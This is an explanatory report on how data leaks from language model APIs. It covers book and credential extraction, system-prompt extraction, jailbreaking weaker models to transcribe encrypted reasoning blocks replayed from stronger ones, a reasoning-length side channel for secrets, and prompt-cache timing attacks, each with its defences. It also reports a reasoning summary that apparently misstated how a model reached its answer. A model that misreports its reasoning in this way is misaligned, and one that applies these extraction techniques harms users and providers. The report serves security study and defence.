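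Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation was correct, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Two models did not comply at first, so the researchers randomly varied the wording and spelling of the instruction until an attempt succeeded. The results for the first Harry Potter novel differed widely between models.

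| Model | Attempts needed to get started | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. They did not have the companies' training data either, but they knew the books were in collections commonly used for training, and no model would produce thousands of words of a particular novel by chance.

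The table shows each model's best run, and the settings differed, so it does not rank the models by risk. The researchers also chose mostly books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They notified the providers on 9 September 2025, and 90 days later, in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four models have since been superseded, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

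### Why a small chance of extraction adds up

Models sample their answers, so a passage that is absent from one answer may appear in another. Probabilistic extraction therefore measures how likely a passage is to appear at least once in a given number of queries.

Suppose one query returns the passage with probability *p*. It then fails to return it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent queries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

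1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a single query has a 0.1% chance of success (*p* = 0.001), the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 1,000 queries and about 95% over 3,000. A tester who tries a prompt ten times and sees nothing has therefore learned very little about whether an attacker who can make thousands of attempts would succeed.

The formula assumes that the queries are independent and that *p* is above zero. If the service always picks the most likely token, repeating a prompt adds almost nothing. Many services restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, such as the top 40. If a passage contains even one token outside that group, *p* is zero and repeating the prompt will never produce it.

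*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) uses this idea to measure security. An API is (*l*, *b*)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected passage of *l* tokens. With *p* = 0.001, the average is 1,000 queries, so *b* is about 10. At *b* = 32, the average is about 4.3 billion.

*b* can be estimated by running the protected text through the model and noting where each correct token ranks among the model's predictions. If a passage has three tokens that rank first, second and fifth, the fifth-ranked token can't have a probability above 1/5, because four others are at least as likely. The chance of getting the whole passage in one query is therefore at most 1 × 1/2 × 1/5, or 1/10, whatever sampling settings the attacker chooses. This bound deliberately assumes an attacker who knows the ranks, which a real attacker would not.

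Liu and colleagues tested the measure on Llama 3.1 8B and on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on Enron's e-mails. They used open models because the method requires the protected text and detailed access to the model's predictions. A provider could audit its own service this way, but an outside customer could not. The study offers a way to set a cautious limit on the risk, but it does not establish how much any commercial API leaks.

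The researchers also found that two common privacy checks can mislead. One is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record changes the model much. The other tests whether an attacker can tell that a particular record was in the training data. Both concern the difference a record makes to the model, whereas extraction depends on how likely the model is to output the text. That likelihood can be high for a predictable or widely quoted passage even if one more copy made little difference. Some passages that were not in the training data were also easy to produce, so a short match is poor evidence of memorisation.

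### Credentials memorised in training

Developers sometimes publish code that still contains a working password or API key. If a provider trains a model on that code, the model may memorise the key. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, studied whether someone who sees only a model's answers could recover such keys.

The researchers trained three open models on code samples containing 100 keys for each of five services. They then collected each model's completions of similar code and used them to train a second model, which they could search without querying the first again. Finally, they discarded candidate keys that had the wrong format or too much repetition.

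With the better choice of second model, this method recovered an average of 35 keys per service from each of two original models and 49 from the third. Taking each model's most likely completion had recovered 28, 30 and 44. The paper reports an improvement over earlier methods of up to 57.1% in its introduction but 25.0% in its conclusion, and the averages support the lower figure.

Because the researchers had planted the keys, they could check which candidates were real and which were invented. With the mildest changes to the prompts, about a quarter of the candidate Google keys were real, but only about 2% of the OpenAI ones. An attacker without the list of planted keys would need another way to tell real keys from invented ones. The test also favoured extraction because the models had just trained on a small set of samples that all contained keys. A key that appears once among trillions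 of tokens is probably much harder to recover.

Zhao and colleagues then tested three deployed models and obtained three keys from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. They found a public match for each key on GitHub but, for ethical reasons, did not test whether the keys worked. A model is very unlikely to produce an existing long random string by chance, so memorisation is a plausible explanation. But a match on GitHub can't prove that the key was in that model's training data, and some of the keys may have expired or been published as examples. Six keys are also too few to show how often this happens.

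### Do the fixes for training data work?

Deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, has had only a small measured effect on extraction, although it should help because models memorise repeated passages more readily. Nasr and colleagues compared two sizes of the open model Pythia, each trained with and without deduplication. With deduplication, their estimate of the number of extractable sequences fell by about 5% for the smaller size and hardly changed for the larger, while the share of output that was copied rose slightly for both. They attribute the weak result to coarse deduplication that left many repeated passages in place. Liu and colleagues warn that aggressive deduplication could make some remaining passages easier to extract, because unusual text was among the most extractable in their tests. They inferred this from the properties of the text and did not compare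 models trained with different amounts of deduplication.

Removing secrets before training is a more direct fix, since a model can't memorise a key that isn't in its training data. Zhao and colleagues recommend stricter cleaning of training data but did not test it. Software can search for keys that follow a known format, but it will probably miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. It is more reliable for the owner of an exposed key to cancel it, because then nobody can use the key even if the model outputs it.

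Further training can make extraction much harder. Liu and colleagues estimated that 20% of the book passages they tested on the original Llama model were extractable at *b* = 32. Chat training and additional training against verbatim copying reduced this to 0.4%, and limiting the token probabilities that the API exposes brought it down to 0.03%. Differential privacy also reduced extraction from GPT-2, but stricter settings added little, particularly for passages of ten tokens, which is a concern for credentials because they are often short.

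Output filters compare an answer with protected text and block the answer if the two match. They can prevent an exact copy from reaching the user, but the provider has to know what text to look for. Ahmed and colleagues had to keep each answer short to avoid filters, which suggests that the filters had some effect, but the researchers still extracted most of a book from three of the four services.

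### Why a system prompt is hard to keep secret

A model receives its system prompt with every request, so it does not need to have memorised the text to repeat it. Users routinely ask models to copy text from earlier in the sequence, for example to quote a document or correct a paragraph, and a model can copy its system prompt in the same way.

To measure extraction properly, a tester writes a set of system prompts, sends the model the same requests under each one, and compares the answers with the originals. The tester can score the proportion of prompts recovered exactly, or the proportion of each prompt's words that appear in long matching stretches, much as Ahmed and colleagues scored books. On the second score, an answer that reproduces 400 words of a 500-word prompt in such stretches gets 80%. This score does not reflect which words leaked, and a leaked password could matter more than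 the rest of the prompt. The tester should also report the number of attempts, for the reason given by the formula above. Someone without the original can only check whether separate sessions produce the same text, and models sometimes output made-up system prompts.

Developers often add an instruction never to reveal the prompt. This may stop casual requests from working, but nothing forces the model to follow the instruction. The model also has to recognise every request for the prompt, including requests to translate it, summarise it or continue from its first line. If the model reveals the prompt in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of success. Some methods don't require the model to repeat the prompt. For example, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* describes a way to work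 out a hidden prompt from the probabilities that an API returns.

A developer can add an output filter that blocks any answer sharing a long run of words with the system prompt. This is easier than filtering training data because the developer has the exact text of the prompt. The filter will miss translations and paraphrases. If the service streams its answers, the first few words may also reach the user before the filter finds a match.

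Developers are therefore safer writing the prompt on the assumption that users will read it. Whether a leak counts as a vulnerability depends largely on what the prompt contained. The wording of a recruitment firm's scoring rules may have commercial value, but a password gives whoever finds it access to another system. Providers and gateways may also store prompts, so a password could leak from their records too. A developer who has already put a password in a system prompt should change it, not just delete it from the prompt, because others may have copied it.

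An application can use a password without showing it to the model. Suppose the recruitment firm's assistant needs to look up interview times in a calendar. The model outputs a request, and the application checks that the recruiter has permission to see that calendar. The application then adds the password and contacts the calendar service. It returns only the interview times to the model, so even a complete copy of the prompt would not contain the password.

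## How was hidden reasoning recovered from encrypted blocks?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often contains more than the answer does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide it from customers, but their APIs return it as an encrypted reasoning block. In July 2026, researchers read the contents of such blocks without breaking the encryption. They sent valid blocks back to the provider in a new conversation, where a cheaper model wrote out the hidden text.

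### Why providers hide the reasoning but still send it

A model's reasoning, also called its chain of thought, can include discarded ideas, results from tools and details about the user. Providers hide it partly because a competitor could use it to train another model, a practice called distillation. The reasoning gives the student model every step of a solution rather than only the result. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which even approximate reconstructions of a model's reasoning made useful training data. A small model trained on them scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone.

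Hiding the reasoning also keeps harmful material from users. Providers train models to leave such material out of their answers, but not necessarily out of their reasoning. Training on the reasoning itself might teach a model to disguise it, which would make the model harder to monitor for bad behaviour.

In a stateless service, the customer keeps the transcript, so the provider has to send the customer the model's reasoning too, in an encrypted block. If a model stops partway through a task to use a tool, for example, it needs its earlier reasoning when the result arrives. The customer's program sends the block back with the next request, and the provider's server decrypts it and gives the text to the model. This arrangement also suits customers who require the provider to keep none of their data.

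### What the encryption guarantees

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption with associated data. The provider holds a secret key *K*. To make a block, its server combines the reasoning *M* with a number that it uses only once, *N*, and some unencrypted associated data, *A*, such as the name of the model. The result is a ciphertext *C* and a short authentication tag *T*:

(*C*, *T*) = Encrypt(*K*, *N*, *A*, *M*)

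When the block comes back, the server uses the key to check that the tag matches the rest of the block. If someone has changed the ciphertext or the associated data, the check fails and the server rejects the block. Without the key, nobody can read the reasoning or make a new block that passes the check. No provider had published the details of its scheme by July 2026, so this account is based on the structure of the blocks and on outsiders' tests.

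The check does not establish that a block has come back to the place where the server made it. If neither the key nor the associated data identifies the customer or the conversation, an unaltered block passes wherever someone sends it. Using a valid block outside its original context is called replay. Panfilov and colleagues distinguish three kinds of compatibility that make replay possible:

- Compatibility across sessions means that the provider accepts a block in another conversation, or in a different position in the same one. Customers can then edit or shorten a conversation, but an attacker can also assemble one that never took place.
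- Compatibility across users means that the provider accepts a block from someone else's account. Anyone who finds a block can then try to have it decrypted.
- Compatibility across models means that one model can continue from reasoning that another produced. This lets customers move to a cheaper model partway through a task, and it lets attackers choose the model that is least likely to refuse them.

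### Green's replay tests

The cryptographer Matthew Green described the first of these tests in May 2026 on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unaltered blocks out of order, in other sessions and in other accounts. OpenAI also accepted them across models, but this worked less well with the Claude models. Green inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers.

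A server can accept a block without its text affecting the model, and most of Green's replays had no visible effect. But in one test, GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number. When Green replayed the block in a new session on a different account, the same number appeared in the output without his asking for it, so the decrypted text had clearly reached the model.

Green could not turn this into a reliable way of reading blocks. When he had told the model to keep a piece of data out of its output, it mostly did, even after he replayed the block elsewhere. He wrote that he suspected some request would work but couldn't prove it, and that he was publishing partly so others could try.

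Green says he sent OpenAI his scripts too late to change its verdict that the report was unreproducible. Anthropic saw no security implications but told him it might change its documentation to warn developers. Green had not recovered any hidden text, so it is understandable that the companies gave the report low priority. Still, he had shown that one customer's block worked in another customer's account, and a provider could have fixed that without waiting for a full attack.

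### How a weaker model transcribed a stronger one's reasoning

In early July, Panfilov and colleagues found a way to read the blocks. They obtained a block from a strong model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and attached it to a request to a weaker model from the same provider, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's server decrypted the block for Haiku just as it would have for Opus, and the researchers used a jailbreak to make Haiku write out the reasoning as an ordinary answer.

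The attack worked because cheaper models often have weaker protection than the strongest models, which are extensively trained not to disclose their reasoning and have filters on their inputs and outputs. An attacker could therefore ask Opus an ordinary question and send the suspicious request only to Haiku. A provider that looked for extraction attempts only in requests to Opus would have missed it.

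In July, every Gemini 3.x model the team tested could use reasoning from all the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could use one another's blocks and those of earlier OpenAI models. Claude models could also use one another's blocks, except that only Fable 5 accepted blocks from Fable 5. Green had a different result with Claude two months earlier, perhaps because the team tested newer models or inserted the block differently.

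Some decoders were also harder to prompt than others. One fixed prompt was enough for Haiku in the main experiments, but GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of OpenAI's suitable models, needed different prompts for different blocks, repeated attempts and ways around its safeguards.

The researchers had no copy of the original reasoning to check the transcripts against, so they compared token counts. Providers bill for hidden reasoning and report how many tokens the model used. The researchers gave each model 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and decoded the resulting blocks. They then sent each transcript back to the original model as ordinary input and compared the API's token count with the number reported for the hidden reasoning.

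In a web summary published with the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.00 between the two counts for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of the transcripts were within 5% of the original length. The transcripts were also about five times as long as the reasoning summaries customers normally receive, so the weaker models had not merely expanded on those summaries to a similar length.

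If the weaker models had invented the text, its length would probably not have matched so closely over so many problems. But a transcript can have the right length and still contain wrong words, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not verify every token. Such errors would hardly matter in a long mathematical argument, but one wrong character would make a password useless.

Some transcripts differed from the official summaries in content as well as length. For one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Opus 4.8's summary described working through the geometry step by step. In the decoded text, the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer, 60, before doing any working. If the transcript is accurate, the summary misled customers about how the model reached its answer.

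### Does the $720 estimate add up?

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 pieces of reasoning with Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720. They assume 12,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output for each, which makes 120 million tokens in each direction. The total therefore implies a combined price of $6 for a million tokens in and a million tokens out:

120 × $6 = $720

The arithmetic is right for decoding, but an attacker may have other costs. Someone who wants new reasoning from Opus also has to pay for Opus to produce it, and decoding costs more if it takes several attempts. The decoding cost would often be lower, though, because 12,000 tokens was the maximum transcript length in the Codeforces test and many transcripts would be shorter. An attacker who collects blocks others have published pays nothing for the original reasoning.

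The researchers spent about $30,000 on API credits for the whole project, including many experiments besides decoding. Even the full amount is small for a company that trains its own models, so cost alone would not have deterred a competitor.

### Credentials in public session logs

Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, which are programs that let a model use tools to carry out tasks. They may do this so that others can reproduce their results. A careful developer removes passwords and personal details from the visible text before publishing, but can't check the encrypted blocks.

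The team collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, where people share code, models and data. It decoded 315,320 blocks and used a language model to label any private information in them. Some sessions came from real users, while others were benchmark runs, in which researchers test an agent on set tasks. One benchmark, ClawBench, gives the agent an invented person's details, including a passport and a payment card, so totals that include benchmark runs overstate the harm to real people.

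| Figure | Sessions covered | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,028 (0.3% of blocks) | All | Blocks with at least one privacy leak |
| 328 (4.9% of sessions) | All | Sessions that leaked at least one sensitive item |
| 912 | All | Different sensitive items, in three categories |
| 704 | Genuine user sessions | Sensitive items |
| 64 | Genuine user sessions | Items that appear nowhere in the visible conversation |

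The items from genuine sessions included 126 credentials: 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. The paper's headline totals are 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. These add up to 549 rather than 912, probably because they cover only two of the three categories. They also appear to include benchmark data, so some of the 182 credentials may not be real users' secrets.

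Most of the 704 items also appeared in the visible conversation, so anyone with the log could have read those without decoding anything. The other 64 may have come from the model's stored memories of the user, or from text the user deleted before publishing. The researchers found that secrets often ended up in the hidden reasoning when a user asked the agent to remove them from a session, because the model listed them there to decide what to delete. In one log, an OpenAI coding model repeated the API keys it was supposed to remove from a project before publication.

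A language model assigned the labels and may have missed some items or misjudged others, and the sample did not cover all public logs. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets, because companies' own agents handle more sensitive data. They did not measure this, and an attacker would first have to obtain those logs.

A developer who wants to share a session should delete the reasoning blocks first. Anyone who has published blocks from a session that involved a password or key should replace it, since someone may have decoded the blocks before the providers acted. The researchers also showed that a block could carry hidden instructions into another person's session, or contain harmful material that the model had withheld from its answer.

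### Did anyone else use the method?

At least one group was trying something similar before the paper came out. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a statement of 30 September 2026, OpenAI says a campaign to extract hidden reasoning began in the first week of July. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to write it out, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It had identified 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it stopped the campaign.

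The figures are counts of attempts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI called them "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but Johnson points out that it published no technical evidence for this. OpenAI also could not say whether all the activity was related.

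In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using a similar method. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot saved encrypted reasoning from Claude and had Claude turn it back into readable text in new sessions. Two providers have now described replay by Moonshot, which makes the accusation more credible, though both compete with the company. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

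Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of distillation in Kimi K3. They took the first 1% of Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning on a problem, placed it at the start of K3's reasoning, and let K3 continue. They then measured how many short word sequences K3's answer shared with the start of Opus's answer. For comparison, they repeated the test with Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines.

The opening fragment raised K3's average overlap with Opus from 0.160 to 0.305 on 15 science and mathematics questions, and from 0.203 to 0.289 on 15 other questions. Inkling's scores hardly changed. An opening fragment of Inkling's reasoning did not significantly affect K3 either, so the effect seems to depend on which model wrote the text.

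This result is exploratory, and the researchers state that it cannot establish distillation. The test used only 30 questions and relied on transcripts that may contain errors, and the researchers did not control how outside services ran the models. K3 might also have picked up Claude's style from Claude-written text on the public web. In a related test, a fragment from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol moved K3's reasoning towards Sol's style. This is consistent with K3 having learned from several companies' outputs, but it does not show how K3 obtained them.

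### How the providers responded

Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings to the providers before publishing. Johnson says they did so in August, while the Italian site Assodigitale implies July. July seems more likely because the paper, dated 10 August, already describes the attacks as no longer working. On 11 August, Green added a note to his Cryptography Engineering post acknowledging that the team had turned his idea into a working attack.

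All the providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers could not repeat their attacks afterwards. According to their web summary, providers mostly tightened the checks on blocks, for example by making a block valid only in its original conversation and for the model that produced it. OpenAI confirmed that the reported attack paths were real. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI closed a route that let someone holding another user's block recover its contents, and added checks that hold back streamed output if it might expose reasoning. OpenAI still had to extend the same protection to copies of its models hosted by partners.

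Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman said the company was developing short-term measures against the behaviour described in the paper, according to Assodigitale. He added that the research had not involved recovering encryption keys, accessing Anthropic's infrastructure or obtaining personal data from its systems. This is consistent with the paper, since the personal data came from logs that users had published. But the attackers didn't need the keys or any special access, because the API decrypted the blocks for them. Google and OpenAI did not comment for Assodigitale's article.

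Panfilov told reporters that the changes stopped this method of recovering private information, but that some reasoning could still be extracted. He believed that removing the risk entirely would require a structural change to the APIs.

### Comparing the remedies

The provider could keep the reasoning on its servers and give the customer only a random identifier. An attacker who found the identifier would have no ciphertext to replay, but the provider would still need to check that the identifier belonged to the account using it. This design requires more storage and a more complicated API, and it conflicts with some customers' requirement that the provider retain no data.

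A provider that prefers a stateless service can bind each block to its context. The simplest way is to put the customer's account number in the associated data. When a block comes back, the server rejects it if that number doesn't match the account making the request. This would have stopped the team from decoding strangers' blocks, but not from replaying its own Opus blocks to Haiku.

Separate keys for each account would have much the same effect, because a block made with one customer's key would fail the check under another's. A customer could still move blocks between conversations within one account. Separate keys would also limit the damage if a key leaked. Green observed that a single shared key covers every customer's reasoning, including that of customers who have asked the provider to retain nothing.

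To prevent that, Panfilov and colleagues propose linking each block to its conversation and to the block before it. The link is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any of its inputs change. In simplified notation, the hash for the next block is:

*h*ₙ₊₁ = H(user ID ‖ session ID ‖ H(block *n* ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

H is the hash function, ‖ joins values together, and the salts are extra values mixed into the hash. The server puts the result in the next block's associated data. If someone moves that block to another account, to another session or after a different block, the hash no longer matches.

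Legitimate customers sometimes need to break this chain, for example when they delete old messages to save space, continue one conversation in two directions, or change models. The researchers suggest keeping a compact record of the chain so that the server can still verify the remaining blocks. They admit that an attacker could replay an entire conversation in its original order, but this is harder than copying a single block.

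| Remedy | Another user's block | The attacker's own block in a new conversation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side storage | Blocked if the server checks ownership | Blocked if the server also checks the conversation | Storage, and retention of customer data |
| User ID in the block | Blocked | Still works | Small |
| Separate key for each account | Blocked | Still works | Managing many keys |
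| Binding to user and conversation | Blocked | Single blocks fail, but a full replay may work | Support for edited and branched conversations |

Providers can also reject any block that comes from a different model. This prevents attackers from choosing a weaker model to decode the block, but customers can no longer carry reasoning over when they switch models. The paper further suggests accepting each block only once, but this would be difficult in a stateless service, where customers may legitimately resend a block with several successive requests.

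New checks do not by themselves protect blocks that people have already published. Panfilov and colleagues recommend protecting these by retiring the old keys and refusing every block made with them. This would prevent customers from resuming old sessions, so the researchers suggest a transition period in which verified owners can exchange their old blocks for new ones.

Binding an encrypted block to its original conversation would not stop an attacker from getting the model to repeat its reasoning there, because the model must be able to read the block to continue from it. *EchoCoT* (2026) describes an attack that recovers hidden reasoning within a single conversation. Panfilov and colleagues therefore also recommend training models to refuse such requests, but they call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden" and advise users never to treat it as confidential storage.

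A provider could avoid the problem of old blocks by deleting the reasoning after each turn, which several providers already allow, but the model would then have to work out some things again. Panfilov and colleagues also consider showing the reasoning openly, at least for older models. Users could then see any private data in it and notice planted instructions, but competitors could copy it and it might reveal harmful material.

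### What the length of the reasoning reveals

Green also found a leak that requires no replay. An attacker can't read the reasoning but can often tell how long it is from the size of the block, the number of tokens billed or the time the model took. If the attacker can make that length depend on a secret, they can use it to infer the secret.

Suppose a developer's system prompt contains a password and tells the model never to disclose it. A computer stores the password as a series of bits, each 0 or 1. The attacker asks the model to do a short calculation if a certain bit is 0 and a long one if it is 1, and to give the same visible answer either way. The model might use 200 tokens of reasoning in the first case and 2,000 in the second. The attacker can infer the bit from the length of the reasoning, even though the answer doesn't contain the password, and can then move on to the next bit.

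Green's post on Cryptography Engineering reports 80 trials on an eight-bit secret, ten for each bit. Repeated trials help because the length of a model's reasoning can vary even when the request is the same. Before classifying the results, an attacker has to learn what short and long reasoning typically look like. Green obtained a very similar signal by timing the responses, so the leak could also affect someone who uses a chat application and never receives an encrypted block.

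At ten trials per bit, recovering a 20-character password stored in 160 bits would take 1,600 requests, which is slow but feasible for an automated attacker if the service doesn't limit requests. Green's test was small and used a calculation chosen to exaggerate the difference, and a model might refuse or make mistakes when asked about individual bits of a real password. He reports extracting secrets he had placed in an application's instructions, but he did not try the method on the public ChatGPT or Claude websites.

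Binding a block to its user and conversation does not fix this, because the attacker sends only legitimate requests and never reuses a block. A provider could pad every block to the same size, but the token count and the response time would still vary. Green suggests that a model might have to check whether a request is acceptable before reasoning about it, but he notes that the check itself often requires reasoning.

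## How can one customer's prompts or outputs reach another?

One customer's data can reach someone else in three main ways. A software fault can deliver it to the wrong account, a shared prompt cache can confirm what another customer has sent, and the sizes of encrypted packets can reveal what a conversation is about. Normally only the software fault exposes the data itself, while an attacker using the cache or packet sizes has to infer the text or its topic.

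### Faults that return the wrong user's data

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after users reported seeing the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI reported four days later that the fault was in redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to read user information from a cache. This cache held account data, not the intermediate values that prompt caching stores.

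The servers kept a pool of open connections to the cache. On each connection, answers came back in the same order as the requests, and the server matched them by position. If the server cancelled a request after sending it, the answer could still arrive and wait on the connection. The next request on that connection, perhaps for a different user, then received the leftover answer. This usually caused an error, but the server accepted the answer if it was of the expected type. A change that OpenAI made that morning greatly increased the number of cancelled requests, and so the number of mix-ups.

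A bug in ChatGPT let some users see other people's conversation titles and possibly the first message of someone else's new conversation. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, e-mail addresses, billing addresses and the last four digits of payment cards, but not full card numbers.

A person needs no special access or skill to receive another user's data through such a fault, but can't choose whose data arrives. OpenAI fixed the bug and added checks that data returned from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. Each check only has to compare two identifiers, so it should barely slow the service.

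Models also invent text, so unfamiliar text in an answer does not prove that a fault like this occurred. A later section discusses an unresolved report about Gemini in which this problem arises.

### What a fast first token reveals

With prompt caching, the first token arrives sooner if the server has recently processed the same opening text. An attacker can measure the time to the first token by limiting the answer to one token and timing the whole response.

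The attacker needs an account whose requests share a cache with the victim's, and must guess the exact text at the start of the victim's prompt. The match must begin at the first token and usually has to be long. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) observed minimum lengths of 256 and 1,024 tokens. Public text can often supply most of that length. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor place long standard instructions before the user's request, and all 17 public examples the researchers collected were over 1,024 tokens.

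Suppose a rival of the recruitment firm obtains what looks like the firm's system prompt. If the rival submits it to the same service, an unusually fast reply suggests that somebody is using that prompt. The same test can show that a particular document is passing through the service. The test can't identify the customer who sent the text, and it works only until the server deletes the cached values.

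Some applications keep a response cache, which stores complete answers and returns them when someone asks a similar question. If customers share this cache, one could receive an answer written for another. A prompt cache never gives an attacker the victim's text, because the server reuses only its own calculations from processing the prompt.

### Comparing two sets of response times

Response times vary with network delays and server load, so a single fast reply is weak evidence that a prompt was cached. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared the times of many replies to prompts that might be in the cache with the times of many replies to prompts that could not be.

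This example uses response times typical of those the researchers recorded for an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. The tester sends eight prompts of random letters, which nobody else can have sent, and eight prompts that each begin with text another user has just submitted.

| Prompts | Response times in milliseconds, fastest first |
|---|---|
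| Random | 76, 80, 88, 89, 92, 96, 103, 119 |
| Probes | 33, 34, 35, 36, 39, 87, 94, 100 |

Five probes were much faster than everything else. The other three probably reached servers that did not have the text cached, since a large service spreads requests over many machines.

Gu and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the shares of the two sets that have finished by a given time:

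*D* = max over *t* of [*F*ₚ(*t*) − *F*ᵣ(*t*)]

Here *F*ₚ(*t*) is the share of probes answered within time *t*, and *F*ᵣ(*t*) is the same share for random prompts. After 40 milliseconds, the service has answered five of the eight probes and none of the random prompts, so the gap is 0.625, the largest at any time. After 100 milliseconds, it has answered all the probes and six of the random prompts, so the gap is only 0.25.

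The tester then asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 different timings into two sets of eight, and 560 of them give a gap of at least 0.625 in this direction. The p-value is 560/12,870, or about 4.4%. Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, so this example would fall far short. They collected 250 timings for each set, which makes a gap of about 0.27 enough.

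### The audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. Each prompt contained 5,000 random letters, and the probe matched the first 95% of the simulated victim's prompt. They looked for caching within one account, then between users in the same organisation, then between unrelated organisations. The researchers controlled all the accounts, so they never probed for real customers' prompts.

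Researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated customers shared a cache. For OpenAI and Azure, this applied to the embedding model. Caches for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were shared only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

The attack was easier on some services than others. At Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate, the test could detect sharing after the victim sent the prompt once. Deep Infra and Lepton required five requests. OpenAI and Azure required 25, perhaps because they spread requests over more servers. A test with 25 victim requests per measurement cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

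A provider may have a cache even if a timing test doesn't detect one. DeepSeek's API reported cached tokens, but the researchers found no measurable difference in its response times. The token counts confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out.

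### Reconstructing a prompt token by token

In principle, an attacker who knows the beginning of a prompt can work out the rest one token at a time, by trying possible next tokens and keeping the one that is already cached. Gu and colleagues could not do this in practice. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token from response times, and a single wrong choice would make every later guess fail. Repeating a measurement was also unreliable, because the first attempt could itself add the wrong guess to the cache.

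The PromptPeek attack in *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) succeeded in a simulated service by using a clearer signal, the order in which a server answers waiting requests. The serving program SGLang gives priority to requests whose openings match the most text already in its cache. If the cache contains "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker submits versions ending in "expert", "specialist" and "manager", the server answers the "expert" version first because it has the longest match.

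PromptPeek recovered all or part of the user's input 99% of the time when the attacker knew the application's prompt template. It succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew nothing in advance. In one case, 60 requests were enough to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height.

Wu and colleagues ran Llama2-13B on a single graphics processor, whereas a commercial provider may spread requests over many. They also assumed that the attacker knew how the server scheduled requests and deleted cached values. Their success rates show how badly this server design can leak, but we can't use them to predict how often the attack would work against OpenAI or Anthropic.

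More recently, Sun and colleagues planted a text on one production route of a commercial service and recovered eight consecutive token positions from it using an account that had no access to the text. To avoid mistaking their own guesses for the victim's text, they compared the results with a second history that contained only the attacker's requests. The planted text carried 16 bits of information, about as much as eight choices from four options each. Free text would be much harder to recover because each position could hold thousands of different tokens.

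### How a gateway can undo the isolation

A provider can keep customers separate only if it can tell them apart. If a gateway sends all its customers' requests under its own credentials, the provider treats them as requests from one organisation and may let them share a cache.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested this with OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies. Between November and December 2025, he compared three arrangements: separate accounts with the provider, separate OpenRouter accounts using OpenRouter's credentials, and separate OpenRouter accounts, each with the customer's own provider key. He measured response times and checked how many input tokens the API reported as cached.

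| Provider | Separate direct accounts | OpenRouter's credentials | Customers' own keys through OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Sharing, with a 100% reported hit rate | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Sharing, from response times (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | 4.8% of probes reported cached text | No sharing detected |

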